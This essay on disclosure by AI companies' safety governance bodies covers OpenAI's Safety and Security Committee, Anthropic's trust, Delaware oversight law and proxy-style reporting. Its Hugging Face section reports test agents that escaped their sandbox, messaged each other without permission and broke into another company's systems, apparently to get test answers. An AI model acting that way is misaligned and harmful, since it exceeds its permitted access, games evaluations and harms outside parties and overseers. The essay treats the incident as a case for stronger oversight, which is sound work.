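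Both redactions leave the field in place and identify the kind of information withheld, so a reader knows that a second condition exists and can ask about it again once the company has fixed the flaw. Most other fields contain nothing dangerous. A company might reasonably hold back an entry until the model is released, since news of a delay can lead customers to switch and affect share prices. Jackson noted that users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models after the GPT-6.1 announcement. But publishing entries a few months late would avoid most of this problem. A harder objection is that publicity might make committee members less frank with one another, which is one reason some people prefer confidential inspection.

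### Two delays out of how many?

With a published record, readers could calculate how often the committee's reviews lead to delays. Two delays in four reviews would mean it had held back half of what it reviewed. Two in 200 would be 1 percent, and a skeptic could fairly wonder whether the other 198 reviews were a formality. Kolter's published testimony includes only the number of delays, not the number of reviews.

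OpenAI's system cards (safety reports on new models) allow a rough guess at how many releases the SSC reviewed. The company's February 2025 update lists three, for o1, Sora and Operator, that came out in the five months or so after the SSC gained its power to delay releases. At that pace there would have been about twelve by the time Kolter testified, so two formal delays would be one in six. The true rate could easily be much lower. OpenAI's pace of release may well have risen, and the update said only that the SSC oversees "major" releases, without defining the word. If the committee also reviews small updates, the rate might be a few percent.

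Even an exact count is weak evidence of how strict a committee is if the committee has reviewed only a few models. If every review had the same independent chance of a delay, two delays in four reviews would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with an underlying chance anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. For two delays in two hundred reviews, the range would be roughly 0.1 to 3.6 percent. Real reviews are neither identical nor independent, so these ranges are if anything too narrow. When there are only a handful of reviews, an outsider will learn more from reading each entry than from the rate of delays.

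The count is least useful when it is zero. Suppose the committees at four companies have each reviewed 40 models. A model is "unready" if it has a serious safety problem that nobody has fixed.

| Company | Unready when management first set a launch date | Fixed before the committee's review | Unready at the review | Delays | Unready models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: powerless committee | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
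| B: management anticipates the committee | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: no problems arise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: committee steps in | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Companies A, B and C all report no delays in 40 reviews. Company B's committee may be the most powerful of the four, because managers fix every problem before its reviews, but its delay count is the same as A's. D's delays make it look better than B, although neither company released an unready model. Ranking companies by number of delays would therefore penalize those where the threat of a delay works best.

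A few extra fields would help to separate these cases:

- **The first launch date management set, and when it set it.** If the date had already slipped before the committee saw the model, something had changed, and the record should say what.
- **Changes made before referral, with the reason written down at the time.** At B some of the reasons would mention the committee. At C there would be no changes to explain.
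- **What the company's own safety staff recommended.** OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that assesses risks and makes recommendations to management. If that group advised waiting and the committee cleared the release anyway, outsiders should know. A committee that delays models only when the staff have already asked for it may be adding little.
- **Requests for information, and the days each one cost.** By Kolter's account, such requests delayed models more often than formal decisions did, so a log of formal decisions alone would miss most of the SSC's known influence.
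- **Safety problems found after release.** Over time this is the clearest difference between A and C.

Management could game parts of the record by setting an unrealistically early launch date so that the committee appears to push it back, or by referring many trivial updates to make the committee look busy. This would be harder if the company had to file the planned date with an outside party, such as the attorney general, before the review began. The written reasons are weaker evidence, because an engineer who fixes a flaw may not know whether the committee had anything to do with it. Even a full record would leave some doubt about whether B's managers were afraid of their committee or simply careful.

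### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board already produces a public record of this kind, though for much smaller decisions. Meta funds the board through the trust whose amended deed the board published. Since January 2021, the board has also published its full decisions on users' posts, including the facts, Meta's explanation, the board's reasoning and any minority views. Its ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law. Its broader policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days. The board's publications cover most of the fields in the table above, and the board writes them itself rather than leaving Meta to summarize its decisions.

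The board also tracks what happens to its recommendations. By 2025 it had made more than 300, and it counted about three-quarters of them as carried out, in progress or, according to Meta, things the company already did. The last group needs care, because advising a company to do what it already does changes nothing. The board distinguishes between recommendations that it could confirm were carried out, using published information, and those that Meta only reported as done. An AI company's record should likewise distinguish between conditions that management accepted and conditions that somebody checked management had met.

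The board has also recorded two things that a list of rulings would miss. Meta sometimes reverses its decision on a post as soon as the board selects the case, and since 2023 the board has published short "summary decisions" on some of these reversals. These summaries are the closest existing equivalent to a log of anticipation at Company B. The board has also disclosed how many of its questions Meta answered. In a 2021 report, it said Meta had fully answered 130 of 156. In the same report, it criticized Meta for not being fully forthcoming about cross-check, a program that gave some prominent users' posts extra review before removal. Outsiders learned from this that the board was working with incomplete information, at a time when the board could still press Meta for more.

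The comparison between Meta's Oversight Board and AI governance bodies has limits. A ruling on one post has almost no effect on Meta's business, so Meta's compliance is a poor guide to how a company would respond to an order delaying its main product for months. The board's reasons also rarely contain anything dangerous to publish. Still, the board shows that regular publication is practical and that an overseer can criticize the company that funds it and keep operating.

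The most persistent criticism is that Meta decides what the board may look at. Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar who studies online speech, objected in 2020 that the board's bylaws gave it a much narrower remit than Meta's early promises had implied. At first users could appeal only when Meta had taken a post down, and the board could not review the systems that decide which posts people see. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Although the board publishes detailed cases, it had no part in this decision, one of Meta's largest policy changes in years, and could only respond afterwards. That April it said that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its regular procedure.

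An AI company could narrow its committee's work in the same way, by sending it only some of the important decisions. The remedy is to list what the committee did not review as well. The record would include every model launch and give a reason for any that management did not refer to the committee. Outsiders could check that list fairly easily, because launches are public. They could not do the same for models that a company is still training or testing. At least one of the models in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased, so a record limited to launches would have omitted it.

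## The case for disclosing what the bodies are told and what staff they have

OpenAI's board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, according to Helen Toner, who was a director at the time. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on a podcast in May 2024, as reported in Bloomberg News' *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024). The board had formal authority, but it could not object to a launch it did not know about. Some campaigners therefore care less about how a veto is worded than about what its holders are told, how soon they are told, and whether they have staff to review the evidence.

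Toner's complaint about safety was more serious. She said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes her as saying that the board took years to act because Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation.

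Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by then, replied that he was disappointed to see Toner revisit these issues. He said an independent review had found that Altman was not dismissed over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. His reply does not contradict what Toner said about the information the board received. Toner lost her seat over the affair and has an interest in how people remember it, but she repeated her account in video testimony for *Musk v. Altman* (Daily Journal). Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), but the verdict does not settle what the directors knew, because Musk's claim was that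 the company had abandoned its charitable mission.

The ChatGPT episode may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI introduced the chatbot quietly, as a model that could hold a conversation, and managers may have thought it too minor to mention to the board. That would strengthen the case for written rules, because it would mean a board can miss the most important launch in its company's history even when nobody intends to deceive it.

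### What OpenAI's committee has a right to see

The restructuring gave the SSC clearer rights. Under paragraph 10 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), its chair receives everything that the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about AI safety and security. Management therefore cannot brief the directors on a safety problem without also informing Kolter.

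But Kolter is entitled only to copies of what management gives the directors, so if it tells them nothing, he is entitled to nothing. A chair with the same right in November 2022 would also have learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. Only the chair has this right. Committee members who sit on the PBC's board get the papers as directors, but the published terms give no such right to a member who sits only on the Foundation's board, as Christiano seems to.

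Paragraph 13 could matter more. It provides for the Support and Services Agreement, which requires the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to the PBC's advanced research, models and employees. If the two sides disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The PBC cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. The Foundation could therefore require the PBC to supply a team of researchers to check the PBC's safety tests.

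It is unclear whether the SSC can do the same, because the agreement is unpublished. The committee may be able to call on PBC staff directly, or it may have to ask the Foundation's board. Most of that board's members also run the company that would bear the cost. The Delaware Department of Justice lists "access to employees of the PBC" among the commitments it secured, but employees may say much less to the committee if a manager is in the room.

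The published terms also set no deadline for telling the SSC about anything. In contrast, California's attorney general must receive notice at least 21 days before the Foundation consents to certain corporate changes, including moving either headquarters out of the state. If such a notice lacks required information, it does not count as filed. The unpublished contract may contain a similar clause for safety incidents, such as a model escaping its test environment. If it doesn't, the SSC has a weaker right to hear about those incidents than the attorney general has to hear about a headquarters move.

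Anthropic's trustees instead have a right to advance notice of major events, which loops found in the charter in force before the share sale. Advance notice matters more to the trust than to the SSC, because the trust's main tool is changing directors, which takes longer than ordering a halt. But Kolter regularly gets papers on whatever safety topics the directors discuss, while the trustees hear only about listed events unless they ask. Advance notice also can't cover accidents. Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's models also got into other organizations' systems during testing, after an outside vendor's setup errors. Neither of the events loops gives as examples, a transfer of a capable model or of most of the shares, would have required Anthropic to tell the trustees about this.

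### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. Copies of the models, working as agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find answers to the test. Not For Private Gain reports that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating without permission and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

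OpenAI missed or did not act on several earlier signs of trouble, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first unauthorized message to May 12. In late May an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, according to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Staff repaired it and restarted the tests on July 7, and the break-in followed within a week. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages the team had seen in May.

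The warning stopped well below the board. If it had not reached the leaders in charge of the response, it had probably not reached the PBC's directors either, so Kolter's right to copies of their papers would not have helped. Management could have complied fully with paragraph 10 without the SSC learning of the warning.

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21, it said it was regularly briefing the SSC on new controls and their impact. Three days later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the SSC was overseeing the investigation, and on July 28 OpenAI added that it would go through the completed review with the committee. The SSC may have both overseen the investigation and received its results, but these roles differ. An overseer can demand that investigators look at something they had planned to skip, while someone who receives a finished report can only react to it.

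All of these statements concern the period after the break-in. In September, Not For Private Gain wrote that the public still did not know whether the SSC had heard about the earlier failures, and asked OpenAI to disclose how it had kept the committee informed and what the committee had done in response. The remedy depends on the answer. If the committee knew in June and let the tests continue, it needs better judgment or different members, but new members would have done no better if nobody told the committee about the failures.

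### Who reads the evidence

The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, reading them would take about 1,170 hours, or four and a half years for a director who gave OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee five hours a week. No director would attempt this, so the committee depends on someone else's summary. An AI model could read everything in an afternoon, but someone would have to check its work, and the most convenient model to use would be one of OpenAI's own.

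Not For Private Gain asked for full-time SSC staff and consulting experts in November 2025, arguing that part-time directors cannot realistically oversee thousands of employees alone. Ten months later, the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to oversight. The Foundation had announced its first full-time hires in March 2026, but they were for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive. When a lawyer asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it had none, called it a "grantmaking organization", and said the PBC is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 13.

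The rating may be harsh, since a lack of public evidence does not prove a lack of staff. The SSC could be borrowing analysts from the PBC under the unpublished agreement, but they would remain management's employees, and management could reassign them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a dispute over such a change. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks from its models, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. If the SSC relies on that team, management can change the committee's main source of evidence by reorganizing staff.

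Since the coalition's report, Christiano has joined the committee, which gives it a member who can personally evaluate technical evidence. This is an improvement, though Christiano is a voting overseer and doesn't have the time an analyst would have to go through logs.

The case for separate SSC staff rests more on their incentives than on the chance that they would have prevented the break-in. On June 27 the people who had to decide whether to stop the tests worked for the company that wanted the results. An analyst who answered only to the SSC would have had less reason to let the tests continue. Extra staff might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's own specialists saw the signs in May without understanding them, and a few SSC analysts might have made the same mistake. OpenAI's automated monitors of its models' reasoning were also not running on these tests, so nobody had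 that evidence to pass on.

### What Delaware law expects of directors

Delaware courts have long dealt with directors who say they were not told about a problem. The leading case, *Caremark* (1996), concerned a health-care company accused of illegally paying doctors for referrals. Under the rule that developed from it, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its reports.

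For years stockholders almost never won on this theory. Then in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. Blue Bell made little besides ice cream, so food safety was central to its survival. According to the complaint, it had no board committee on food safety, no rule that managers must report safety problems to the board and no regular time for discussing them. Managers had received several worrying test results, but the board's minutes did not record them. Blue Bell pointed out that it had safety manuals and government inspections, but the court held that these did not show that the *board* had tried to stay informed.

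The Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that managers reported on safety only when they chose to. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the court added that senior officers have their own duty to pass serious warnings upwards. That duty fits the Hugging Face incident best, because the warning there never reached a board.

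Minutes are crucial in these cases. Stockholders can demand to inspect certain company records before they sue, and when minutes don't mention a subject, judges have inferred that the directors never discussed it. Delaware narrowed this inspection right in 2025, mostly to formal records such as minutes and the papers directors received, so anything missing from those records is now harder for an outsider to find. The drawback is that lawyers may respond by advising boards to write as little as possible.

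The duty applies to the directors of Anthropic and of OpenAI's PBC, but it fits their special governance bodies poorly. Anthropic's trustees are not directors. The SSC belongs to a nonprofit, which has no stockholders to sue, so an attorney general would have to act. (David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a nonprofit's board should not accept incomplete information from its chief executive, but he was describing good practice.) The standard is also low, because directors only have to try to set up a reporting system, and a clumsy one is usually enough. Courts have mostly applied the duty to breaches of law, not ordinary business risks. California's AI safety law may help, because it penalizes large developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks, which gives stockholders a legal violation to cite.

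So *Caremark* is useful to campaigners mainly as a list of what a judge would look for: a responsible committee, a fixed schedule, reports that managers cannot choose to skip, and minutes that record what the committee heard. Campaigners should not expect it to lead to much enforcement.

### Notices, budgets and a channel for staff

A company can publish its rules for informing a governance body without publishing the information itself, so most of these demands carry little security risk. The rules should specify which events require notice and how quickly the company must give it. The table lists four possible triggers with illustrative deadlines and applies them to events at OpenAI over the summer.

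| Event that requires notice | Deadline | When the SSC would have heard in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone finds that a model has exceeded its permitted access in training or testing | Three days | By about the start of June |
| Staff link suspicious activity to a model and let the work continue | One day | June 28 |
| Management wants to restart work it paused over a safety or security problem | Before the restart | By July 7 |
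| Staff learn that a model has affected an outside party | Same day | July 20, after the break-in |

Three of the four notices would have reached the committee before the break-in, the earliest by more than a month. This test favors the triggers because they were based on the incident itself, and the next failure may look different. The first trigger could also produce too many notices. One OpenAI employee said that related incidents had "been happening for a while," according to Not For Private Gain, and directors who receive a notice every day will soon stop reading them. The same demand therefore includes staff who can sort the notices.

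The deadlines are not extreme by current standards. California's law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company's own safety committee should presumably hear about an incident before the state does.

Companies should also publish how many requests for information each body made, how many management answered in full, how long the answers took, and the reason for every refusal. The number of refusals means little without the number of requests, because a body might have no refusals only because it requested nothing. The SSC evidently does make requests, since Kolter testified that they had delayed models.

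The audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a listed company's accounts, is a good precedent for money and advice. Under American securities rules, it can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay what the committee considers appropriate. Anthropic's audit committee has had this power since the company listed. Campaigners could ask for the same terms for the trust and the SSC, and for the company to disclose three figures each year: the amount the body can spend without management's consent, the amount it spent, and the number of full-time staff who answer only to it. The company should count borrowed employees separately and say who sets their pay. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI for specific numbers for a similar reason, so that outsiders can follow them over time.

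Independent counsel matters most when the body and the company disagree about what a contract means, because the company's lawyers cannot advise both sides. OpenAI's nonprofit and its business do not clearly have separate lawyers. The person who signed the memorandum for the nonprofit was a deputy general counsel of one of the nonprofit's business subsidiaries. The PBC's chief compliance officer helps train the directors who sit on both boards in their duties to the nonprofit. Neither arrangement is improper, but Not For Private Gain has reason to ask whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer.

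The last demand is that employees have a way to reach the body without going through their managers. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, at least two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the SSC and two other groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the rules were. They also denied being the source of a leak to the press. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right about the dismissals, but if the letter is even partly right that staff are afraid to speak, the SSC is now less likely to hear about the next warning.

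California's law already requires large developers to let certain employees report catastrophic risks anonymously, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. A company should say whether its trust or safety committee also receives the reports, how many arrived in the past year, and whether the body can question the staff involved without a manager present. It could also promise to notify the body before dismissing anyone who has worked on a safety investigation. Professional standards for internal auditors similarly call for the board to approve the chief auditor's removal. Advance notice would have given the SSC a chance to question at least Korbak and Balesni, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, while they were still at OpenAI.

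## The case for an annual governance report modelled on the proxy statement

Outsiders have learned most of what they know about these bodies from events that nobody planned as disclosure. Kolter described the SSC's two delays because Musk sued OpenAI, and Anthropic published its trust agreement because it wanted to sell shares. OpenAI mentioned its briefings to the SSC only after its models had broken into another company. Outsiders learned only what each event happened to bring out, and none of these events is likely to recur next year. People who favor an annual report want to require companies to answer the same questions on a form every year, whether or not anything dramatic has happened.

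The main advantage of a fixed form is that it makes omissions visible. If the form has a line for agreements about how stockholders vote, a company with a secret side agreement has to disclose it, leave the line blank or falsely write "none".

A yearly form would also put good and bad news under the same heading, whereas a company can otherwise choose which to publicize. According to the business ethics professor Kingston, Anthropic announced on April 14, 2026, that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of its board. They lost that majority in May, when a resignation left one of the trust's seats empty.

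Finally, an annual report lets readers compare one year with the next. American nonprofits file a public tax return every year, with a line for the organization's mission. For several years, OpenAI's nonprofit used that line to describe AI that "safely benefits humanity", but its return for 2024 left out "safely". *OpenAI Report Card*, a one-year assessment by critics of the company, counts this as removing safety from the mission. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public change to the mission since the restructuring. Both could be right, because the line on the return only summarizes the mission. This disagreement is possible only because every return includes that line.

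Anthropic has never had to publish such a return, because a PBC is taxed like any other company. To trace Anthropic's stated purpose, the software developer Willison (2026) had to use the old charters that Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. The purpose in the 2021 version was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and in later versions it was to do so for humanity's long-term benefit.

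### What listed companies have to report

The most developed form of this kind is the proxy statement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, sets its contents mainly through a rulebook called Regulation S-K. For events that cannot wait for the yearly filing, a company files a short notice called a Form 8-K, usually within four business days. These are the requirements that matter most for governance:

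| Rule | What the company must report |
|---|---|
| Item 407: independence | Which directors count as independent, and what kinds of ties the board considered in deciding this |
| Item 407: meetings | How often the board and its main committees met, and the name of any director who attended fewer than 75 percent of their meetings |
| Item 407: committees | What the audit, pay and nominating committees do, and where to find their charters (written terms of reference) |
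| Item 407: risk | The board's role in overseeing the company's risks |
| Item 403: ownership | Who holds more than 5 percent of any class of voting stock, and what directors and top executives own |
| Item 404: related parties | Deals above $120,000 in which a director, top executive, large stockholder or close relative has a material interest |
| Form 8-K, Item 5.02 | A director's departure, including any disagreement with the company that caused it |
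| Form 8-K, Item 5.03 | Changes to the charter or bylaws that no proxy statement has already disclosed |
| Form 8-K, Item 5.07 | The results of stockholder votes, with the number of votes on each side |

These rules may change. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, began a review of Regulation S-K and invited comments on how to simplify it. Since the SEC could remove some of the required items, campaigners would do better to copy the useful ones into their own demands than to ask AI companies to "follow the proxy rules".

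The related-party rule shows how much a routine form can add. It requires a listed company to check every year for its directors' and executives' interests in companies it deals with, whether or not anyone has sued. OpenAI is still private, so the public learned about many of its directors' business interests from documents in *Musk v. Altman*. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, about two months after the restructuring OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell OpenAI electricity.

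Even so, the rule might not have required disclosure of the Cerebras contract. It exempts an interest that arises only from owning less than 10 percent of the other company, counting the combined holdings of all the directors, executives and other insiders concerned. Whether the exception applies depends on how much the three men owned. The rule would more likely require disclosure of the Helion deal, and it covers proposed deals as well as signed ones. A version of the form designed for safety could drop the exception, because a small stake in a supplier can be worth more to a director than anything OpenAI pays them.

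The attendance rule has a similar weakness. Suppose a board meets eight times and its audit committee twelve. A director who misses five board meetings but attends every committee meeting has attended 15 of 20 meetings, exactly 75 percent, so the company does not have to name them. Most proxy statements report only that every director reached the threshold, though listing each member's actual attendance would take just one more column.

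Item 403 covers only voting stock, so on its own it would not require Anthropic to name the largest holders of its nonvoting Class N shares. Anthropic named them in its prospectus anyway. Zinner reports that the prospectus listed Amazon's stake as 14.6 percent of the company's stock and Google's as 13.4 percent. Campaigners could ask Anthropic to publish these figures every year.

### Directors who leave in protest

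The rule on resignations is the most useful of these for judging practical authority, because it is one of the few American rules that make a company publish a dissenter's own words. If a director leaves because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the circumstances and file any letter the director wrote about them. It must also show the director its account and file any reply.

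The rule worked slowly in its best-known test. In May 2006 the investor Tom Perkins resigned from the board of the computer company Hewlett-Packard in protest at how its chairwoman had investigated leaks to the press. The company announced his departure without giving a reason. It maintained that his quarrel was with the chairwoman, not with the company. Perkins objected, the facts came out that September, and in 2007 the SEC found that Hewlett-Packard should have disclosed the disagreement, though it imposed no fine. The episode suggests that the rule depends on a director who is willing to challenge the company, but also that it gives such a director a legal requirement to cite.

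The rule covers directors, but Anthropic's trustees are not directors. If a trustee resigned because the company had ignored their advice, no item of Form 8-K would clearly require Anthropic to report it. The same would be true at OpenAI if its PBC listed its shares. Kolter and Christiano, the two SSC members with the fewest ties to the business, sit on the Foundation's board but not on the PBC's, so the company could leave their protests out of its filings.

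The same gap affects much of the form. A company has to report how often its directors met and describe its audit committee. It doesn't have to report how often a trust above the board met, or describe a safety committee that belongs to another organization. If Anthropic's trustees had not met at all in 2027, its proxy statement could leave this out and still be complete. The SEC's rules are based on the assumption that the board holds the power, but these companies have deliberately put some of it elsewhere.

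### What the form leaves out

Even where the rules apply, they cover a body's existence and membership much more than its decisions. A proxy statement does not have to include minutes, the arguments on each side of a question, or anything the board refused to approve. No item specifically requires a company to report that directors delayed a product on safety grounds.

The one item that comes close, on the oversight of risk, often produces a paragraph that could describe almost any company. Boeing had to respond to this item throughout the period when, its stockholders alleged, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. It did not have to state which committee, if any, was responsible for the risk most likely to kill passengers, though a careful reader could have searched the committees' charters for the word "safety". A better item would require a company to name its most serious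 safety risks and, for each one, the body responsible and the dates on which that body discussed it.

Companies write these filings for investors, and lawyers check every sentence. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's S-1 played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company that wants to look like a normal investment has reason to write that way, and reporting every year might not make it more frank.

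An annual report can also come too late. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and delayed its successor within a single month. If the company reported on its committees every December, readers would learn what the SSC had concluded about those models long after people had begun to use them. This is an argument for copying the 8-K as well as the proxy statement, by requiring notice within days of a change to a body's powers, the departure of a member, or any use of an override.

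I think the stronger objection is that a company can answer every question and still be badly governed.

Lévesque (2026) compared the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?* and concluded that all three end up resolving tensions in favor of financial interest. If so, a report that describes structures in detail would draw attention to differences that hardly matter. The useful parts would be those covering occasions when safety and revenue conflicted.

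### What Anthropic must now file

Anthropic has to follow these rules now that it is listed, but it has not yet had to produce a full year's disclosure. If its financial year ends in December, its first annual report is due by the end of March 2027. The governance information has to appear in that report or in another filing, usually the proxy statement, by the end of April. After that, readers can compare each year's disclosure with the previous one. The Form 8-K requirements already apply, so Anthropic would have four business days to report a director's resignation.

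Some of Nasdaq's rules on how a board must be organized may not apply. Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company", which under Nasdaq's rules means that one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. Such a company may do without three things that Nasdaq normally requires:

- a majority of independent directors on the board
- a pay committee made up of independent directors
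- independent directors' control over nominations to the board

A controlled company still needs an independent audit committee, and its independent directors must hold regular meetings without management. It must also disclose which exemptions it uses and why it qualifies. Anthropic's explanation of why it qualifies would deserve close reading, because both the founders, who have most of the general vote, and the trust, which fills most of the board seats, could claim to be in control.

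Anthropic appears to use at least one exemption. Its president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee, and executives do not count as independent. This might be temporary, since newly listed companies also get a year to comply with some of these rules. The committee's makeup matters for the trust because the committee gets advance notice of new trustees.

A form tailored to these bodies would also reveal details that are easy to miss. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement. If that approval comes from outside the trust, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors, less than a majority. The number entered under "seats the body can fill without anyone else's consent" would make this clear.

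The memorandum requires OpenAI's PBC to have a majority of independent directors and three committees with only independent directors, which is stricter than what Nasdaq requires of a controlled company. But Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the three committees exist or of who sits on them. Anthropic, by contrast, may follow looser rules but has to tell the public how it does so.

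### Delaware's benefit statement

Delaware law also requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement about its public benefit at least once every two years. The statement must include the objectives the board has set for promoting that benefit, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, facts about how well the company has met the objectives, and an assessment of its success. It must also address the interests of the people whom the company's conduct affects.

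A governance report would seem to fit in this statement, but the requirement is weak. The company has to send the statement only to stockholders, and the board chooses both the objectives and the standards. No outsider has to check it. A company may choose to commit itself in its charter or bylaws to report more often, publish the statement or use an outside standard. Other states have similar laws that require benefit corporations to publish reports, but in 2015 the law professor J. Haskell Murray found that most of the companies he checked had not produced one.

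The law also does not require the statement to cover who made the decisions. A company could report truthfully that its models had helped doctors and its safety research had advanced, without mentioning whether its trust had ever met.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Report

Anthropic has gone beyond Delaware's minimum by making its report public and promising to publish one every year. In the foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith, and that the public is owed an honest accounting. The report assesses the company against five "pillars". The first two are that the technical problems of AI safety are solved and that safe practice becomes universal, backed by law. The other three concern democracy and global stability, prosperity, and the sharing of AI's benefits.

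These are goals for the world, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic controls only some of what would achieve them. That makes them hard to use as a test. If AI weakens democracies over the next year, Anthropic can reasonably say it was one company among many, and if they grow stronger it can claim some of the credit. The foreword gives more concrete examples, including a World Health Organization office that now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day, and more than 33,000 serious security flaws that people found with Claude's help. These are evidence that the product is useful, but they don't show who can stop the company from releasing it.

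The LTBT's closing commentary, two pages after the twelve on the pillars, is the part that bears on authority. Giving the trustees their own space is a good idea, and few companies offer their overseers anything like it. Its value as evidence depends on whether it reports events. "We advised against X, and management went ahead" would be evidence about practical authority, and so would the date the trustees received an important notice. General praise or concern would show the trustees' opinions but not how they had used their powers. Campaigners could also ask who had the final say over the text, because a commentary that management can edit is weaker evidence than one the trustees can publish without management's approval.

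The second edition may be more informative than the first, because readers can see which measures got worse and ask about any that Anthropic replaced. A fixed list of questions would help the trustees' commentary even more, since trustees writing a free-form essay can skip an awkward subject without readers noticing.

### The report OpenAI owes

OpenAI has a firmer obligation. When the restructuring went through, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". To give the public one way to check, paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year demonstrating its progress towards the mission.

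Not For Private Gain said that no report had appeared by early September 2026, and it expected the first one soon because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. There was still no sign of a report in news coverage by early December, though OpenAI could have posted one without attracting attention. "At least annually" most naturally means that the first report was due by late October 2026, but OpenAI might argue that it can finish a full calendar year first.

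The wording is also weak because a company that must "demonstrate progress" can comply with a list of achievements. Not For Private Gain expects the Foundation's grants to feature prominently because they are what OpenAI has been most willing to discuss. The coalition therefore published eight topics that the report should cover. The table compares them with what was already public.

| Topic | What the public knew by early December 2026 |
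|---|---|
| What counts as a "safety and security" decision | Whatever the SSC's members decide counts; the contract's own wording is unpublished |
| When and how the SSC has used its authority | Two formal delays before mid-May, without dates or reasons |
| Staff, money and technology for the SSC | No sign of dedicated staff |
| How the SSC learned of incidents | Briefings after the Hugging Face break-in; nothing about the weeks before it |
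| How directors handle their duties to two boards | Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board; no published example of a conflict |
| How OpenAI would carry out its "stop-and-assist" promise | The promise is still on its website, without a plan |
| Whether a share listing would affect the Foundation's control | OpenAI has filed preliminary paperwork; no confirmation that the SSC's contract would survive |
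| How the PBC decides which directors are independent | No published standard or list of names |

The stop-and-assist promise comes from OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles separate from its legal charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another careful, well-intentioned project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The term means AI that could do most economically valuable work better than people. Keeping this promise would cost the company an enormous amount, so any serious preparation for it would be much stronger evidence of who is in charge than a sentence reaffirming it.

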